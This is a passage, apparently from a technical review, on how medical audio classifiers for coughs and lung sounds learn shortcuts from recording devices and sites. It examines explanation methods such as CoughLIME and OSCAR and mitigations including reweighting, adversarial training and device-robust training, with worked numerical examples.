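This is the total t in the logistic regression formula. They then fitted a second, simpler model that predicts the log-odds from which segments are intact. In its plainest form, this is

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

where v is 1 for an intact segment and 0 for a masked one. The weight w is the segment's importance. If masking the third segment typically lowers the probability from 0.88 (log-odds of 2) to 0.50 (log-odds of 0), w₃ is 2. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, both fit equations like this but differ in how they weight the copies. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can also handle segments that matter only in combination.

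To find out which version worked best, the team used sounds whose position they knew, such as the word "little" in a sentence or a kick drum in a sequence of drum hits. A good explanation should rank those moments highest. Every version was almost perfect at finding "little". The random forest did best on all five datasets.

Many researchers judge explanations differently, by deleting the segments ranked highest and measuring how far the model's score falls. For the drums, SHAP came first on that test but last when the explanations were checked against the known positions. This is a problem for medicine. Nobody knows which part of a cough carries the sign of tuberculosis, so researchers can't check an explanation against the right answer.

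Bolaños and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding coughs to every "happy" sentence in a collection of emotional speech. The classifier's ROC-AUC for happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943. They used this example to illustrate how explanations can uncover such a problem, although a cough in the middle of a sentence is a very easy shortcut to find.

Masking can also create a cue. Silencing a segment could make any recording look more like one from a phone that inserts digital silence, such as the Moto G9 Power. If that phone was more common among patients in the training data, that resemblance alone might raise the model's score.

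### Frequency bands and gradients

Researchers can mask frequencies as well as moments. *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* (2025) splits speech into equally sized frequency bands and estimates the importance of each. In *CoughLIME* (2022), Wullenweber, Akman and Schuller tried five ways of dividing a cough recording. They tested them on CIdeR, the COVID-19 network, trained this time on a different set of coughs.

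They deleted the parts that CoughLIME ranked highest and counted how often the network's diagnosis stayed the same, then did the same with randomly chosen parts. These are the average differences between the two:

| How CoughLIME divided the recording | Difference |
|---|---|
| At quiet moments, to separate the coughs | 19.5 percentage points |
| Into stretches of time | 13.3 |
| Into frequency bands | 9.4 |
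| By loudness and frequency together | 5.7 |
| Into recurring spectral patterns | 4.1 |

All five methods therefore found parts that mattered more than random ones. The ranking doesn't show that frequency is less important to the network than timing, because deleting a whole cough changes a recording more than deleting one frequency band. An accurate explanation also doesn't make the diagnosis accurate, as CIdeR's near-chance scores on unfamiliar datasets show.

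Gradient methods use the network's internal calculations. The gradient is how much the score would change if one cell of the spectrogram (one frequency at one moment) became slightly stronger. Integrated Gradients adds up these amounts as the input changes gradually from a blank spectrogram to the real one. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the score to the input, dividing the score among the numbers in each layer. These methods need access to the network, whereas masking needs only its scores and would work on a commercial product whose code is secret.

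Saky, Arefin and colleagues (2026) used Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients to map which parts of the input influenced a network that classifies respiratory recordings as healthy or as one of four lung conditions (*Explainable Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Recording-Level Classification of Respiratory Audio Signals*). The network was about 91% accurate on held-out recordings from the same dataset but recognised healthy people poorly in the ICBHI lung sounds. The team treats the maps as an analysis of the network's behaviour, not as clinical validation. This caution is sensible because a highlighted region could contain a crackle, a trace of the stethoscope, or both.

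People can easily mistake a plausible explanation map for a correct one. *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach* (2024) compares several methods on 73 recordings, 15 of them from people with COVID-19. It reports that its method linked the classifier's decisions to coughs, rather than noise or throat-clearing, more than the other methods did. This is an advantage only if the classifier used the coughs, because if it used the noise, the other methods were more accurate.

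*Development and clinical validation of Swaasa AI platform* illustrates a tuberculosis model's decisions by colouring the parts of a recording that favoured a diagnosis green and the parts that counted against it red. If researchers record patients and the comparison group on different equipment, as in the Swaasa study that Ma and colleagues criticised, a green patch over a cough could reflect either the patient's lungs or the equipment.

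### Turning the important moments into words

An explanation of one recording doesn't show what a classifier does in general. Bolaños and colleagues summarised many explanations at once in their study of wind and birdsong. They masked 100-millisecond segments as before, kept the most important tenth of each clip and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models, AI systems that can describe sounds in text, then captioned what remained.

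For each class of sound, a text-only language model read the captions of 30 clips and listed five concepts that recurred in that class and set it apart from the others. It did this separately for each of the six captioning models. The researchers kept a concept only if at least three of the six lists contained it. These were the results, with the number of lists in brackets:

| Target and added sound | Score with added sound | Score without it | Concepts after training without it | Concepts after training with it |
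|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Beep (4), applause (3), crowd noise (3), explosion (3) | Laughter (5), applause (4) |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking (6), animal sounds (3) | Dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping (6) | Bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Car engine (4), vehicle horn (3) | Male speech (5), car engine (4) |
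| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Water flowing (5) | Speaking (4), water splashing (3) |

(The two scores are for the classifiers trained with the added sound.)

The method clearly exposed three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned: laughter, male speech and female speech. It correctly produced no clock concept for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use the clock.

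The explanation described the wind only as "continuous sound". Bolaños and colleagues argue that this still helps, because a person could listen to the clips and identify the sound. But they already knew about the wind. They could also compare the explanation with one for a classifier trained without wind, where the phrase was missing. Someone checking a medical product would rarely have such a classifier.

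One of the six captioning models, Audio Flamingo Next, identified the wind, but no other model did, so the three-vote rule removed it. The rule is meant to filter out invented sounds, but some still got through. Captions from at least three models led to the label "explosion" for the dense noise of applause, and captions from four led to "sneezing" for a small dog's high-pitched sounds. "Beep" probably came from music that the masking had chopped into fragments.

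The researchers see "crowd noise" and "beep" as a strength, because these concepts may reveal shortcuts that nobody planted. Of the 30 applause clips they explained, 21 had labels related to crowds and 15 had labels related to music. However, they didn't test whether the classifier did worse without those sounds, so whether it relies on them still needs checking.

### What the method would miss in a cough

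Bolaños and colleagues did not test their explanation method on medical recordings, so any claim about its usefulness for coughs is an inference. It should work best for audible events that happen at particular moments, such as a door closing or a nurse speaking. It would probably work badly for the trace a microphone leaves, which is present in every frame.

In an invented example, a one-second recording has ten segments. The phone's frequency response adds 2 to the log-odds of tuberculosis, or 0.2 per segment, and a real sign of disease adds 0.5 in the segment with the cough. The explanation gives that segment an importance of 0.7 and the other nine 0.2 each. Showing only the top tenth of segments leaves just the cough, although the phone contributed four times as much to the log-odds. Without the phone's contribution, the estimated probability of tuberculosis would be 0.62 instead of 0.92.

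The phone's contribution might not be spread evenly across a real recording. Noise obscures the microphone's frequency response less when the sound is loud, so a classifier that relied entirely on the microphone could still produce a map that peaks at the cough, which a doctor might find reassuring. The attention weights in Frost and colleagues' network favoured the first burst of each cough, but they too could reflect the microphone rather than the cough itself.

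Masking frequencies could reveal a trace confined to one band but, like filtering, wouldn't show whether the band mattered because of the lungs or the phone. Captions would add little, because they describe events such as "laughter" or "car engine", not a 4-decibel dip at 3,000 Hz. A captioning system would most likely label the recording as just a cough.

### Comparing two maps

Researchers can also look for a hidden shortcut by checking whether a disease classifier relies on the same parts of the input as a classifier for the suspected cue. This check doesn't require anyone to perceive the cue. Achara and colleagues developed such a method for images, called OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations).

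In one test, researchers looked for a link between a patient's sex and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They trained three networks. The suspect network learned to detect fluid from 10,000 images in which nearly all the women had fluid and nearly all the men did not. The baseline network learned the same task from images with equal numbers in each group. The third network learned to predict sex.

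The researchers made a Grad-CAM map for each network and each test image, divided the maps into regions, and ranked the regions by importance. They then used each region's median rank across all test images to produce one overall ranking per network. If the suspect network relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex network's.

The rankings might also be similar simply because both networks pay attention to the chest. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever similarity the baseline can explain:

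ρ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

Here 1 is the suspect network, 2 is the sex network, 3 is the baseline, and each r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings. For example, if r₁₂ is 0.60 and the other two are 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.47.

For the X-rays, the partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and how the team divided the images. For brain scans with a similar link between sex and Alzheimer's disease, the figure was 0.89. As the researchers made the X-ray training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero. But for one type of network, a simple classifier could predict sex from the embeddings almost as well after balanced training (ROC-AUC 0.909) as after the most biased training (0.924). This supports Brown and colleagues' finding that a network can contain information without relying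 on it.

OSCAR also distinguishes shortcuts confined to one area from those spread across the image. In photographs of faces, where the researchers had linked hair colour to gender, the shortcut was concentrated around the lower face. Reducing the influence of those regions raised one network's accuracy for its worst-classified group from 21% to 75%. In the X-rays, the cue seemed more spread out, perhaps because breast tissue shadows much of the image. The same correction raised the worst group's accuracy only from 26% to 30% in one network and slightly lowered it in another. A microphone's effect on a cough recording is probably more like the cue in the X-rays.

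An audio version would need three networks: the disease classifier being tested, a classifier that identifies the phone, and a baseline disease classifier trained on data in which the phone and the disease are unrelated. The Zambian recordings could provide the baseline's training data, because many of the same people coughed into several devices.

OSCAR compares the same region in every image, so the recordings would also have to line up. Their frequencies already do, since 3,000 Hz is at the same height in every spectrogram, but the cough may come early in one clip and late in another. Researchers could therefore rank frequency bands and ignore timing, or shift the clips so that all the coughs start together. *A XAI-based Framework for Frequency Subband Characterization of Cough Spectrograms* (2025) describes earlier work close to the first option, in which researchers weighted cough spectrograms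 by maps of their important regions, then analysed which frequencies stood out.

With 20 or 30 bands, the correlation would be imprecise, and a chance match is more likely because neighbouring bands tend to be similar. Someone would also have to suspect the phone and record which one staff used. Even then, a high correlation would not be proof. Achara and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and don't assume that the baseline is free of shortcuts.

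### Making the cue audible

*Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that for audio tasks, a sound is a more intuitive explanation than a picture. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) describes earlier work on "audible heatmaps", which present an explanation as sound. CoughLIME does this by recombining the most important parts of a recording and playing the result.

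Playing the explanation aloud could help a clinician hear a cue that people had overlooked, such as a hum, or one that a louder sound had masked. It wouldn't help if the cue was too high to hear or too fine for the ear to separate, because the cue would be just as high or fine in the explanation.

In principle, software could alter a recording to make it easier to hear. Playing it at quarter speed turns 12,000 Hz into 3,000 Hz and stretches a 0.77-second cough to about three seconds. This makes high sounds audible but doesn't help a listener tell them apart. Two tones 100 Hz apart near 8,000 Hz become 25 Hz apart near 2,000 Hz, and at both frequencies the gap is only about a tenth of the width of the ear's filter.

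Subtracting 7,000 Hz from every frequency in the band works better for this purpose. The tones stay 100 Hz apart but move to near 1,000 Hz, where the filter is only 133 Hz wide.

Turning up the volume helps listeners hear faint sounds, provided that nothing louder masks them. To hear a slight difference in the shape of the spectrum, they need a comparison. Software could exaggerate a phone's 4-decibel dip to 12 decibels, but it would need a reference for how the cough sounded without the dip. Recording the same cough on two phones would provide that reference, and a listener could then hear the two versions one after the other.

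CoughLIME provides no evidence that clinicians could use such sounds, because Wullenweber and colleagues left tests with medical and non-expert listeners to future work. Clinicians would probably find this difficult, since the hospital staff in Smith and colleagues' experiment struggled to diagnose even ordinary coughs, and a cough shifted down by 7,000 Hz would be less familiar. An audio engineer might learn more from it, for example by recognising the effects of file compression.

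### Should clinicians rely on explanations?

Supporters think explanations give doctors grounds to accept or reject a result. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that when a doctor and a system disagree, an explanation can help show which is wrong. It says this works mainly for systematic errors, because random ones are much harder to spot. A shortcut is a systematic error, so in that respect an explanation should help expose it. But a health worker may disagree with a score because of the patient's fever or weight loss, and if the explanation points to something in the cough that she can't hear, she has no way to judge it.

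Some evidence suggests that explanations help clinicians judge when to trust an AI system. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays with the help of an AI system. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the areas that had influenced it, and they were more likely to follow it when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. This benefit may not extend to cues people cannot hear, because a radiologist can look at a highlighted area and judge for herself whether it contains a lesion.

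*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) prioritises thorough validation over explanation. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises part of their argument, which is that explanations can be useful for studying a model overall, but a user often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense and relies on intuition instead. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* also warns against explanations that a second model produces after the fact.

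One objection is that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. Hatherley and colleagues reply that approximations can be useful, as they are throughout science. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports the same reply, using the ideal gas law as an example. This is a good answer to the general objection, but scientists know when the gas law is accurate because they have compared it with measurements. The equivalent test for a cough classifier would be to plant inaudible shortcuts and check whether the explanations reveal them.

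Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that explanations failed to expose spurious correlations in some research, and looked reassuring even for untrained models in other research. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that clinicians seem less able to catch major errors when a model emphasises explanations, perhaps because they become overconfident. After a study of the highlighted maps used to explain medical imaging models, the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar told Harvard Catalyst that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

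Cinà and colleagues defend explanations, but they make a distinction that weakens the case for using them with coughs. If a system bases its prediction on a patient's glucose level, a doctor understands what that means and can judge whether it makes sense. If the system highlights part of an image, she can't be sure it responded to the same thing she sees there. A spectrogram is more like the image. Some measured features, such as the length of a cough, are easy to understand, but a doctor can't use the fact that the 12th MFCC was unusually high.

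They also suggest that developers could use explanations, without relying on the doctor, to discard an implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial. This seems the most promising use of explanations when the cues are inaudible, because developers can follow up a suspicious map with new recordings, which a health worker with a waiting patient can't do.

Critics of explanations often point out that doctors prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work, as long as trials show that the drugs work. *To explain or not to explain?* describes a similar view that clinicians care more about validated performance than about how a system reaches its answer. Cinà and colleagues respond that medicine already demands more understanding for some tools than for others. For instance, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because someone has to control the ways the machines can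 fail.

Drugs are also an imperfect comparison for sound classifiers, because a tablet has the same ingredients wherever it is taken, while a cough recording depends on the phone. When a model fails validation, as most of the eleven did in Lima, a developer who wants to repair it still has to find out which cues it was using.

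## Can better data or training remove the shortcut?

The most reliable way to remove a shortcut is to collect recordings that don't contain it. Researchers can also process the sound or change how the model learns, but these methods work well only if the data include enough people with and without the disease who were recorded under the same conditions.

### Collecting the recordings

If everyone at a clinic coughs into the same phone, in the same room, with the same staff, none of these things can help a model tell people with the disease from people without it at that clinic. Staff who know that someone has tuberculosis may still stand further away or hold the phone differently. Researchers can prevent this by recording everyone who arrives with a cough before anyone knows their test result, which also means that both groups come from the same queue.

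Differences between clinics are harder to remove. In the two-site study, most patients came from site A and most non-patients from site B. If both phones were used equally at both sites, identifying the phone would give an ROC-AUC of 0.50, but identifying the room would still give 0.80. Researchers can't choose which clinic a patient goes to, so they must recruit the same mix of patients and non-patients at each site or correct for the difference during training.

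Recording each cough on several devices at once, as researchers did in Zambia, breaks the link between phone and diagnosis without requiring more patients. Any link between room and diagnosis remains, because the devices all record the cough in the same room.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers treat the device, site, recruitment route and protocol as possible confounders from the start, and document them in detail. They also suggest studying each device's frequency response, gain control, compression, noise processing and microphone placement. Since phone makers disclose little about these, a team may have to measure them, for example by playing the same sweeping tone into every phone each week. Weekly tests could also show when a software update has changed the recorded sound.

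### Many phones or one?

Zhang and colleagues describe two strategies for future research. One is to collect much larger datasets using many phones in many countries, so that models learn to handle the variety found in practice. The other is to use a small set of devices with known, stable properties and a fixed protocol.

The first strategy suits an app that health workers would install on their own phones. Its main drawback is that it needs many people. If researchers use 20 phone models at two sites and give each person one phone, there are 80 combinations of phone, site and diagnosis, and they need enough people in each. Zhang and colleagues warn that adding phones can create new shortcuts if some phones are more common where the disease is more common. Recording every cough on several phones reduces this risk, but there isn't room to put all 20 in front of one patient.

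Using a standard device reduces the number of participants needed and makes a model's errors easier to interpret, but someone has to buy the device for every clinic and replace it when the manufacturer discontinues it. The model may also fail on recordings from other devices. In Zambia, the Galaxy A22 was more useful for training than the professional recorder, so the best device isn't necessarily the one with the best microphone. For a health programme that supplies its own equipment, a standard device seems the better choice, at least until someone has collected a large, balanced set of recordings from many phones.

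### Subtracting the microphone

Researchers can remove part of a microphone's effect from existing recordings. On a logarithmic scale, the room (R) and microphone (M) add the same amount at each frequency to every frame of the cough (X), so the average over all frames of the recording (Y) is approximately

average of log|Yᵢ(f)| = average of log|Xᵢ(f)| + log|R(f)| + log|M(f)|

Subtracting this average from each frame cancels R and M:

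log|Yᵢ(f)| − average of log|Yᵢ(f)| = log|Xᵢ(f)| − average of log|Xᵢ(f)|

However, this also removes the cough's own average spectrum. If tuberculosis weakens one frequency by the same amount throughout a cough, the subtraction removes that sign of disease too. This table shows invented levels at 3,000 Hz, in decibels, for a recording with one loud frame and one quiet one:

| Recording | Loud | Quiet | Average | After subtraction |
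|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat phone, healthy person | 60 | 40 | 50 | +10, −10 |
| Phone that weakens 3,000 Hz by 4 dB | 56 | 36 | 46 | +10, −10 |
| Flat phone, disease that weakens 3,000 Hz by 4 dB | 56 | 36 | 46 | +10, −10 |
| Flat phone with gain control | 55 | 45 | 50 | +5, −5 |
| Flat phone with noise suppression | 60 | 20 | 40 | +20, −20 |

The first three recordings become identical. The last two still differ from the others because gain control and noise suppression treat loud and quiet frames differently, so neither has a fixed effect to subtract. A sign of disease that changes during the cough would partly remain for the same reason. If the disease weakened only the loud frame, the result would be +8 and −8.

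Another option is to estimate the device's effect from the background and subtract that from the cough. This needn't remove a constant sign of disease, but the background also contains the noise of the room. *Mitigating Stethoscope-Induced Shortcuts in Respiratory Sound Classification under Federated Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a version of this on lung sounds from three recording devices. The researchers computed embeddings with CLAP, the network trained to match sounds with descriptions, and subtracted each device's average for the intervals without a labelled sound. They also tried whitening, which suppresses the directions in which the devices' embeddings differ most. They then classified each recording by looking at the 50 most similar ones:

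| Embeddings | Device identified correctly | Lung sound identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.54% | 72.94% |
| Background average subtracted | 87.86% | 73.01% |
| Whitened | 69.53% | 72.02% |

Subtracting the average removed little information about the device. Whitening removed much more, judged against the roughly 60% accuracy of always guessing the most common device (based on the paper's counts). But whitening also made the lung sounds harder to identify, so the researchers conclude that information about the device and the disease overlaps.

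That decline was less than one percentage point, but the original embeddings contained little information about lung sounds. Always answering "normal" would be right about 67% of the time, so whitening removed roughly a sixth of the embeddings' advantage over that baseline. Without a margin of error, this is only weak evidence that removing information about the device also removes signs of disease.

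### Band limits and file formats

Researchers can also discard frequencies that reveal more about the equipment than the patient. In their conservative design, Zhang and colleagues removed everything above 8,000 Hz because they expected most useful information about coughs to lie below it. Saky and colleagues resampled all their respiratory recordings to 16 kHz and kept only frequencies from 100 to 2,000 Hz.

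Such a narrow band could remove useful information from coughs, since it excludes 2,500 Hz, where healthy non-smokers' airways carried sound better than other people's. A limit of 8,000 Hz is safer, but Salvi and colleagues could still identify the phone most of the time from 16 kHz recordings, which have the same limit.

Converting every file to the same format removes simple differences, such as the sampling rates in the COVID-19 competition, if researchers also remove the frequencies above the lowest upper limit of any recording in the dataset. Leaving out the competition's 30 low-rate cough recordings would have allowed a higher cutoff and preserved more of the sound in the others.

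### Balancing the groups

If the recordings still contain a shortcut, researchers can give some people more weight during training. They often do this to make the two diagnoses count equally, but that doesn't remove a link between diagnosis and phone. To remove it, they can balance every combination of device, site and label. Each person's weight is then

w = N / (G × n)

where N is the total number of people, G is the number of combinations, and n is the number of people in that person's combination. The two-site study has four combinations because each site has its own phone:

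| Group | People | Weight when balancing labels | Total weight | Weight when balancing all three | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, patients | 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.625 | 50 |
| Site A, non-patients | 20 | 1 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Site B, patients | 20 | 1 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Site B, non-patients | 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.625 | 50 |

The study already has 100 patients and 100 non-patients, so balancing the labels changes nothing, and a recording from site A's phone still has an 80% chance of coming from someone with the disease. Balancing all three lowers that chance to 50%, so recognising the phone no longer helps the model. The predicted probabilities also no longer reflect how common the disease is at each site, so clinics need to account for that separately.

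Balancing makes the data less informative because the model relies more heavily on fewer people. A standard estimate of the effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 40,000 / 312.5 = 128, so the 200 people provide about as much information as 128 equally weighted people.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size much more when device and disease almost coincide. Suppose site A has 99 patients and one non-patient, and site B has the reverse. The one non-patient at site A and the one patient at site B each get a weight of 50, which together make up half the total weight, and the effective sample size falls from 200 to about eight. The model could then learn those two people's coughs instead of the disease. If everyone at site A were a patient, no weighting could balance the groups.

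Zhang and colleagues dropped a third Zambian clinic from their analysis because only one person there had tuberculosis. If they had kept it and balanced the training data by clinic and diagnosis, that person's coughs would have made up a sixth of the data.

They balanced the groups by duplicating coughs from the smaller groups. Their conservative design also included several other changes, so we don't know how much the balancing contributed.

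### Training a model to forget the phone

Adversarial training tries to remove information about the phone from the embedding. It uses an encoder, which turns each recording into an embedding, and two classifiers, which use the embedding to predict the disease and the device. Each classifier has a loss, a number that gets larger as its predictions get worse. The device classifier learns to reduce its own loss, while the encoder learns to reduce

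disease loss − λ × device loss

The encoder therefore improves its total by making the disease easier to predict or the device harder to predict. The number λ sets how much device prediction counts toward that total.

*Privacy-aware Early Detection of COVID-19 through Adversarial Training* (2022) uses this formula with λ = 1 to hide personal attributes. It uses a gradient reversal layer, which passes the embedding to the second classifier unchanged but reverses the direction of the adjustments sent back to the encoder. *Towards a Generalizable Speech Marker for Parkinson's Disease Diagnosis* (2025) uses the same layer with an adjustable λ. Its formula has a plus sign because the layer does the reversing.

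Researchers can train a model to avoid the shortcut without any data from the clinics that will use the model. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a method that instead requires them to identify variables whose link to the disease is likely to change in a new place. For a sound classifier, the phone used for recording is an obvious candidate.

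The method breaks down when device and disease almost coincide, because an encoder can't hide the phone without also hiding the disease. Suppose λ is 2. With two equally common outcomes, the usual loss is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.69 for an uninformative 50% prediction. These are the encoder's totals for an embedding that perfectly reveals the disease but nothing else, and for one that reveals nothing:

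| Share of people whose phone matches their diagnosis | Reveals only the disease | Reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 − 2 × 0.50 = −1.00 | 0.69 − 2 × 0.69 = −0.69 |
| 99% | 0 − 2 × 0.056 = −0.11 | 0.69 − 2 × 0.69 = −0.69 |

The encoder is trained to minimize the total. At 80%, detecting the disease gives the lower total, but at 99%, discarding everything does, because the diagnosis is then nearly always enough to guess the phone.

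Lowering λ creates the opposite problem. With λ at 0.5, an embedding that used a weak but real sign of disease and had a disease loss of 0.60 would have a total of about 0.30. An embedding that revealed only the phone would have a lower total, 0.06, so the encoder would learn the shortcut.

Even without this difficulty, adversarial training may remove only part of the unwanted information. *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (2026) used it to make speakers harder to recognise. In one test, accuracy at recognising speakers fell from 0.67 to 0.60, while the ROC-AUC for the medical task fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. The researchers had split the data by recording, so the same person could be in both the training and test sets. The medical score may have held up because the model didn't depend on recognising people, or because it could still recognise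 them well enough. In another test, adversarial training did not significantly reduce accuracy at recognising speakers, which was 0.73 afterwards.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Worst-group training focuses on whichever group the model handles worst. It chooses the model's parameters, θ, to achieve

min over θ of (max over g of L(θ, g))

where L(θ, g) is the average loss in group g, such as non-patients recorded on site A's phone.

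In the two-site study, a model that recognises only the phone is right for 80% of people. But it misclassifies every non-patient at site A and every patient at site B, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. A model that is right for 70% of each group has lower overall accuracy but a worst-group accuracy of 70%.

This method also fails when the recording device almost perfectly predicts disease. If site A has 99 patients and one non-patient, the average loss for its non-patients is that one person's loss. A large network can reduce this loss to nearly zero by memorising that person's coughs, while still relying on the sound of the phone to classify everyone else. Researchers can limit memorisation, but they can't learn from one person how non-patients in general sound on that phone.

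### Removing a shortcut nobody has identified

Balancing, adversarial training and worst-group training all require records of the suspected confounder. Müller and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need these records. They put a second network, which they call a lens, in front of an image classifier and trained it to make small changes to each image that lowered the classifier's performance. The lens is meant to erase simple, highly predictive details so that the classifier has to learn something else.

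They planted shortcuts in training images and tested on images without them. When the shortcut was a coloured dot that revealed the answer, the lens raised accuracy from 28.5% to 70.5%, compared with 75.1% for ordinary training without a shortcut. The lens also worked well for a logo that distinguished geese from pelicans, raising accuracy from 51.9% to 74.1%. It helped less with a text watermark spread across the whole image, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 61.0%, where guessing would give about 50%.

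An audio version might remove a beep or a click, but a microphone affects every frame and many frequencies, so it is more like the watermark. Müller and colleagues leave such widespread shortcuts to future work.

### Tests on unfamiliar stethoscopes

Recent tests on lung sounds give little reason to think that training methods can make up for a lack of suitable recordings. The 2026 stethoscope study tested several methods in a simulation in which each hospital uses one device and shares its model's parameters but not its recordings. The researchers trained on two devices and tested on a third. The scores below are averages of sensitivity and specificity, so always answering "normal" would score 50:

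| Unfamiliar device | CLAP, standard training | CLAP, new method | Audio transformer, ordinary training | Audio transformer, stethoscope-guided training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKGC417L | 49.97 | 52.82 | 53.99 | 52.10 |
| Meditron | 52.33 | 54.60 | 61.88 | 57.38 |
| Yunting | 45.71 | 65.69 | 48.38 | 58.64 |

The new method passes recordings through random filters during training, so they sound as if they came from many different stethoscopes. It also hides the device's name in the accompanying text and encourages the hospitals' models to learn in similar ways. It scored higher than standard training on all three devices. Removing the random filters lowered its scores by about five points, which suggests that simulating more devices helps.

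But an audio transformer with no special correction for devices did better on two of the three devices. Stethoscope-guided training, which discourages a network from grouping recordings by device, raised the transformer's score on one device and lowered it on the other two, so none of the methods was clearly best.

The scores are also too low for medical use. On the AKGC417L, the new method correctly classified 92% of normal breathing cycles but only 14% of abnormal ones. On the two devices used for training, it scored 80.45.

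Unfamiliar equipment may not be the only reason for the drop. The AKGC417L recordings came from just 31 people, and 36% of the breathing cycles had only crackles, compared with 13% for each of the other two devices. The Yunting recordings came from children, while recordings from the other two devices came from the ICBHI dataset, where nearly every patient was recorded with only one device. So training a network to ignore the device could also make it ignore real differences between patients.

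### Does the length of the embedding matter?

We can picture an embedding as an arrow with a length and a direction. Abu Ayoub and colleagues argue that background noise mainly changes the length, so a classifier that compares only directions should rely less on background shortcuts. Such a classifier uses cosine similarity:

cos θ = q · p / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

q is the new sound's embedding, p is the average embedding of a category, and the double bars denote length. For example, the arrows (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, although their tips are 2.5 apart.

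To test the idea, the researchers built SpurAudio from five public sound collections. They paired each of 38 types of foreground sound with four backgrounds. For example, they mixed coughs with wind, a vacuum cleaner, a thunderstorm or dripping water. They made 50,116 five-second mixtures, and two people rated them for problems such as an inaudible background. The final dataset contains 16,378 mixtures.

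In each test, a classifier saw one or five examples of each of five new sounds and then had to classify ten more of each. In half of the comparison, each type of sound kept its usual backgrounds. In the other half, the backgrounds changed. These are some of the results with five examples:

| Encoder | Classifier | Usual backgrounds | Changed backgrounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (Conv64) | Ordinary | 75.79% | 63.14% | 12.65 |
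| Small network (Conv64) | Cosine | 65.20% | 59.23% | 5.97 |
| Deeper network (ResNet12) | Ordinary | 79.42% | 68.58% | 10.84 |
| Deeper network (ResNet12) | Cosine | 76.18% | 64.97% | 11.21 |
| CLAP | Ordinary | 95.50% | 87.03% | 8.47 |
| CLAP | Cosine | 95.32% | 86.61% | 8.71 |

The cosine classifier halved the gap for the small network. But it was also less accurate than the ordinary classifier when backgrounds changed, so the ordinary one was still the better choice for an unfamiliar room. The cosine classifier didn't reduce the gap for the deeper network, CLAP, or the three other large networks in the main comparison.

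Measurements of the embeddings are consistent with part of the theory. Across 15 versions of the small network, adding a background shortened the average embedding by 19% to 36%, while the cosine similarity to the average clean sound of the same type fell by at most 0.025. In one version, the length fell from 83.26 to 58.69 and the similarity from 0.938 to 0.928.

However, a classifier can still use a small change in direction. If a siren and a thunderstorm shorten an embedding equally, the length can't distinguish them, but a slight difference in direction might. The gaps that remain with the cosine classifiers suggest these classifiers did use such differences. Abu Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that deeper networks mix information about the background into the direction.

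More examples made the problem worse for the small network. With the ordinary classifier, the gap grew from 6.67 percentage points with one example of each sound to 12.65 with five. The added examples had the same backgrounds, so they also gave the classifier more evidence for the shortcut.

The most successful methods classified all the unlabelled test sounds together, using similarities among them. One of these methods, Proto-LP, used with CLAP, scored 97.43% with the usual backgrounds and 95.68% with changed ones. Such methods would be harder to use in a clinic, where a health worker needs an answer for one patient. Each test also contained equal numbers of each kind of sound, whereas most people screened for tuberculosis don't have it.

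SpurAudio tests whether a classifier can tell a cough from a pig or a chainsaw, which is much easier than telling one disease from another. It also adds background sounds but doesn't change the microphone. A microphone strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, which could easily change an embedding's direction, so comparing directions alone may not remove the microphone's effect.

### Do larger audio models help?

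A foundation model is a large network that researchers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. If that data includes many kinds of recordings, the model might learn to separate a sound from its recording conditions.

In SpurAudio, large models were much more accurate than the small network but still depended on the background. With a common classifier that compares each sound to the average of each category, CLAP scored 86.98% with changed backgrounds, compared with 61.17% for the small network. But changing the backgrounds nearly tripled CLAP's error rate, from 4.70% to 13.02%. With the same classifier, the accuracy of Qwen2-Audio, a model with seven billion parameters, fell by 9.73 percentage points, slightly more than CLAP's 8.32.

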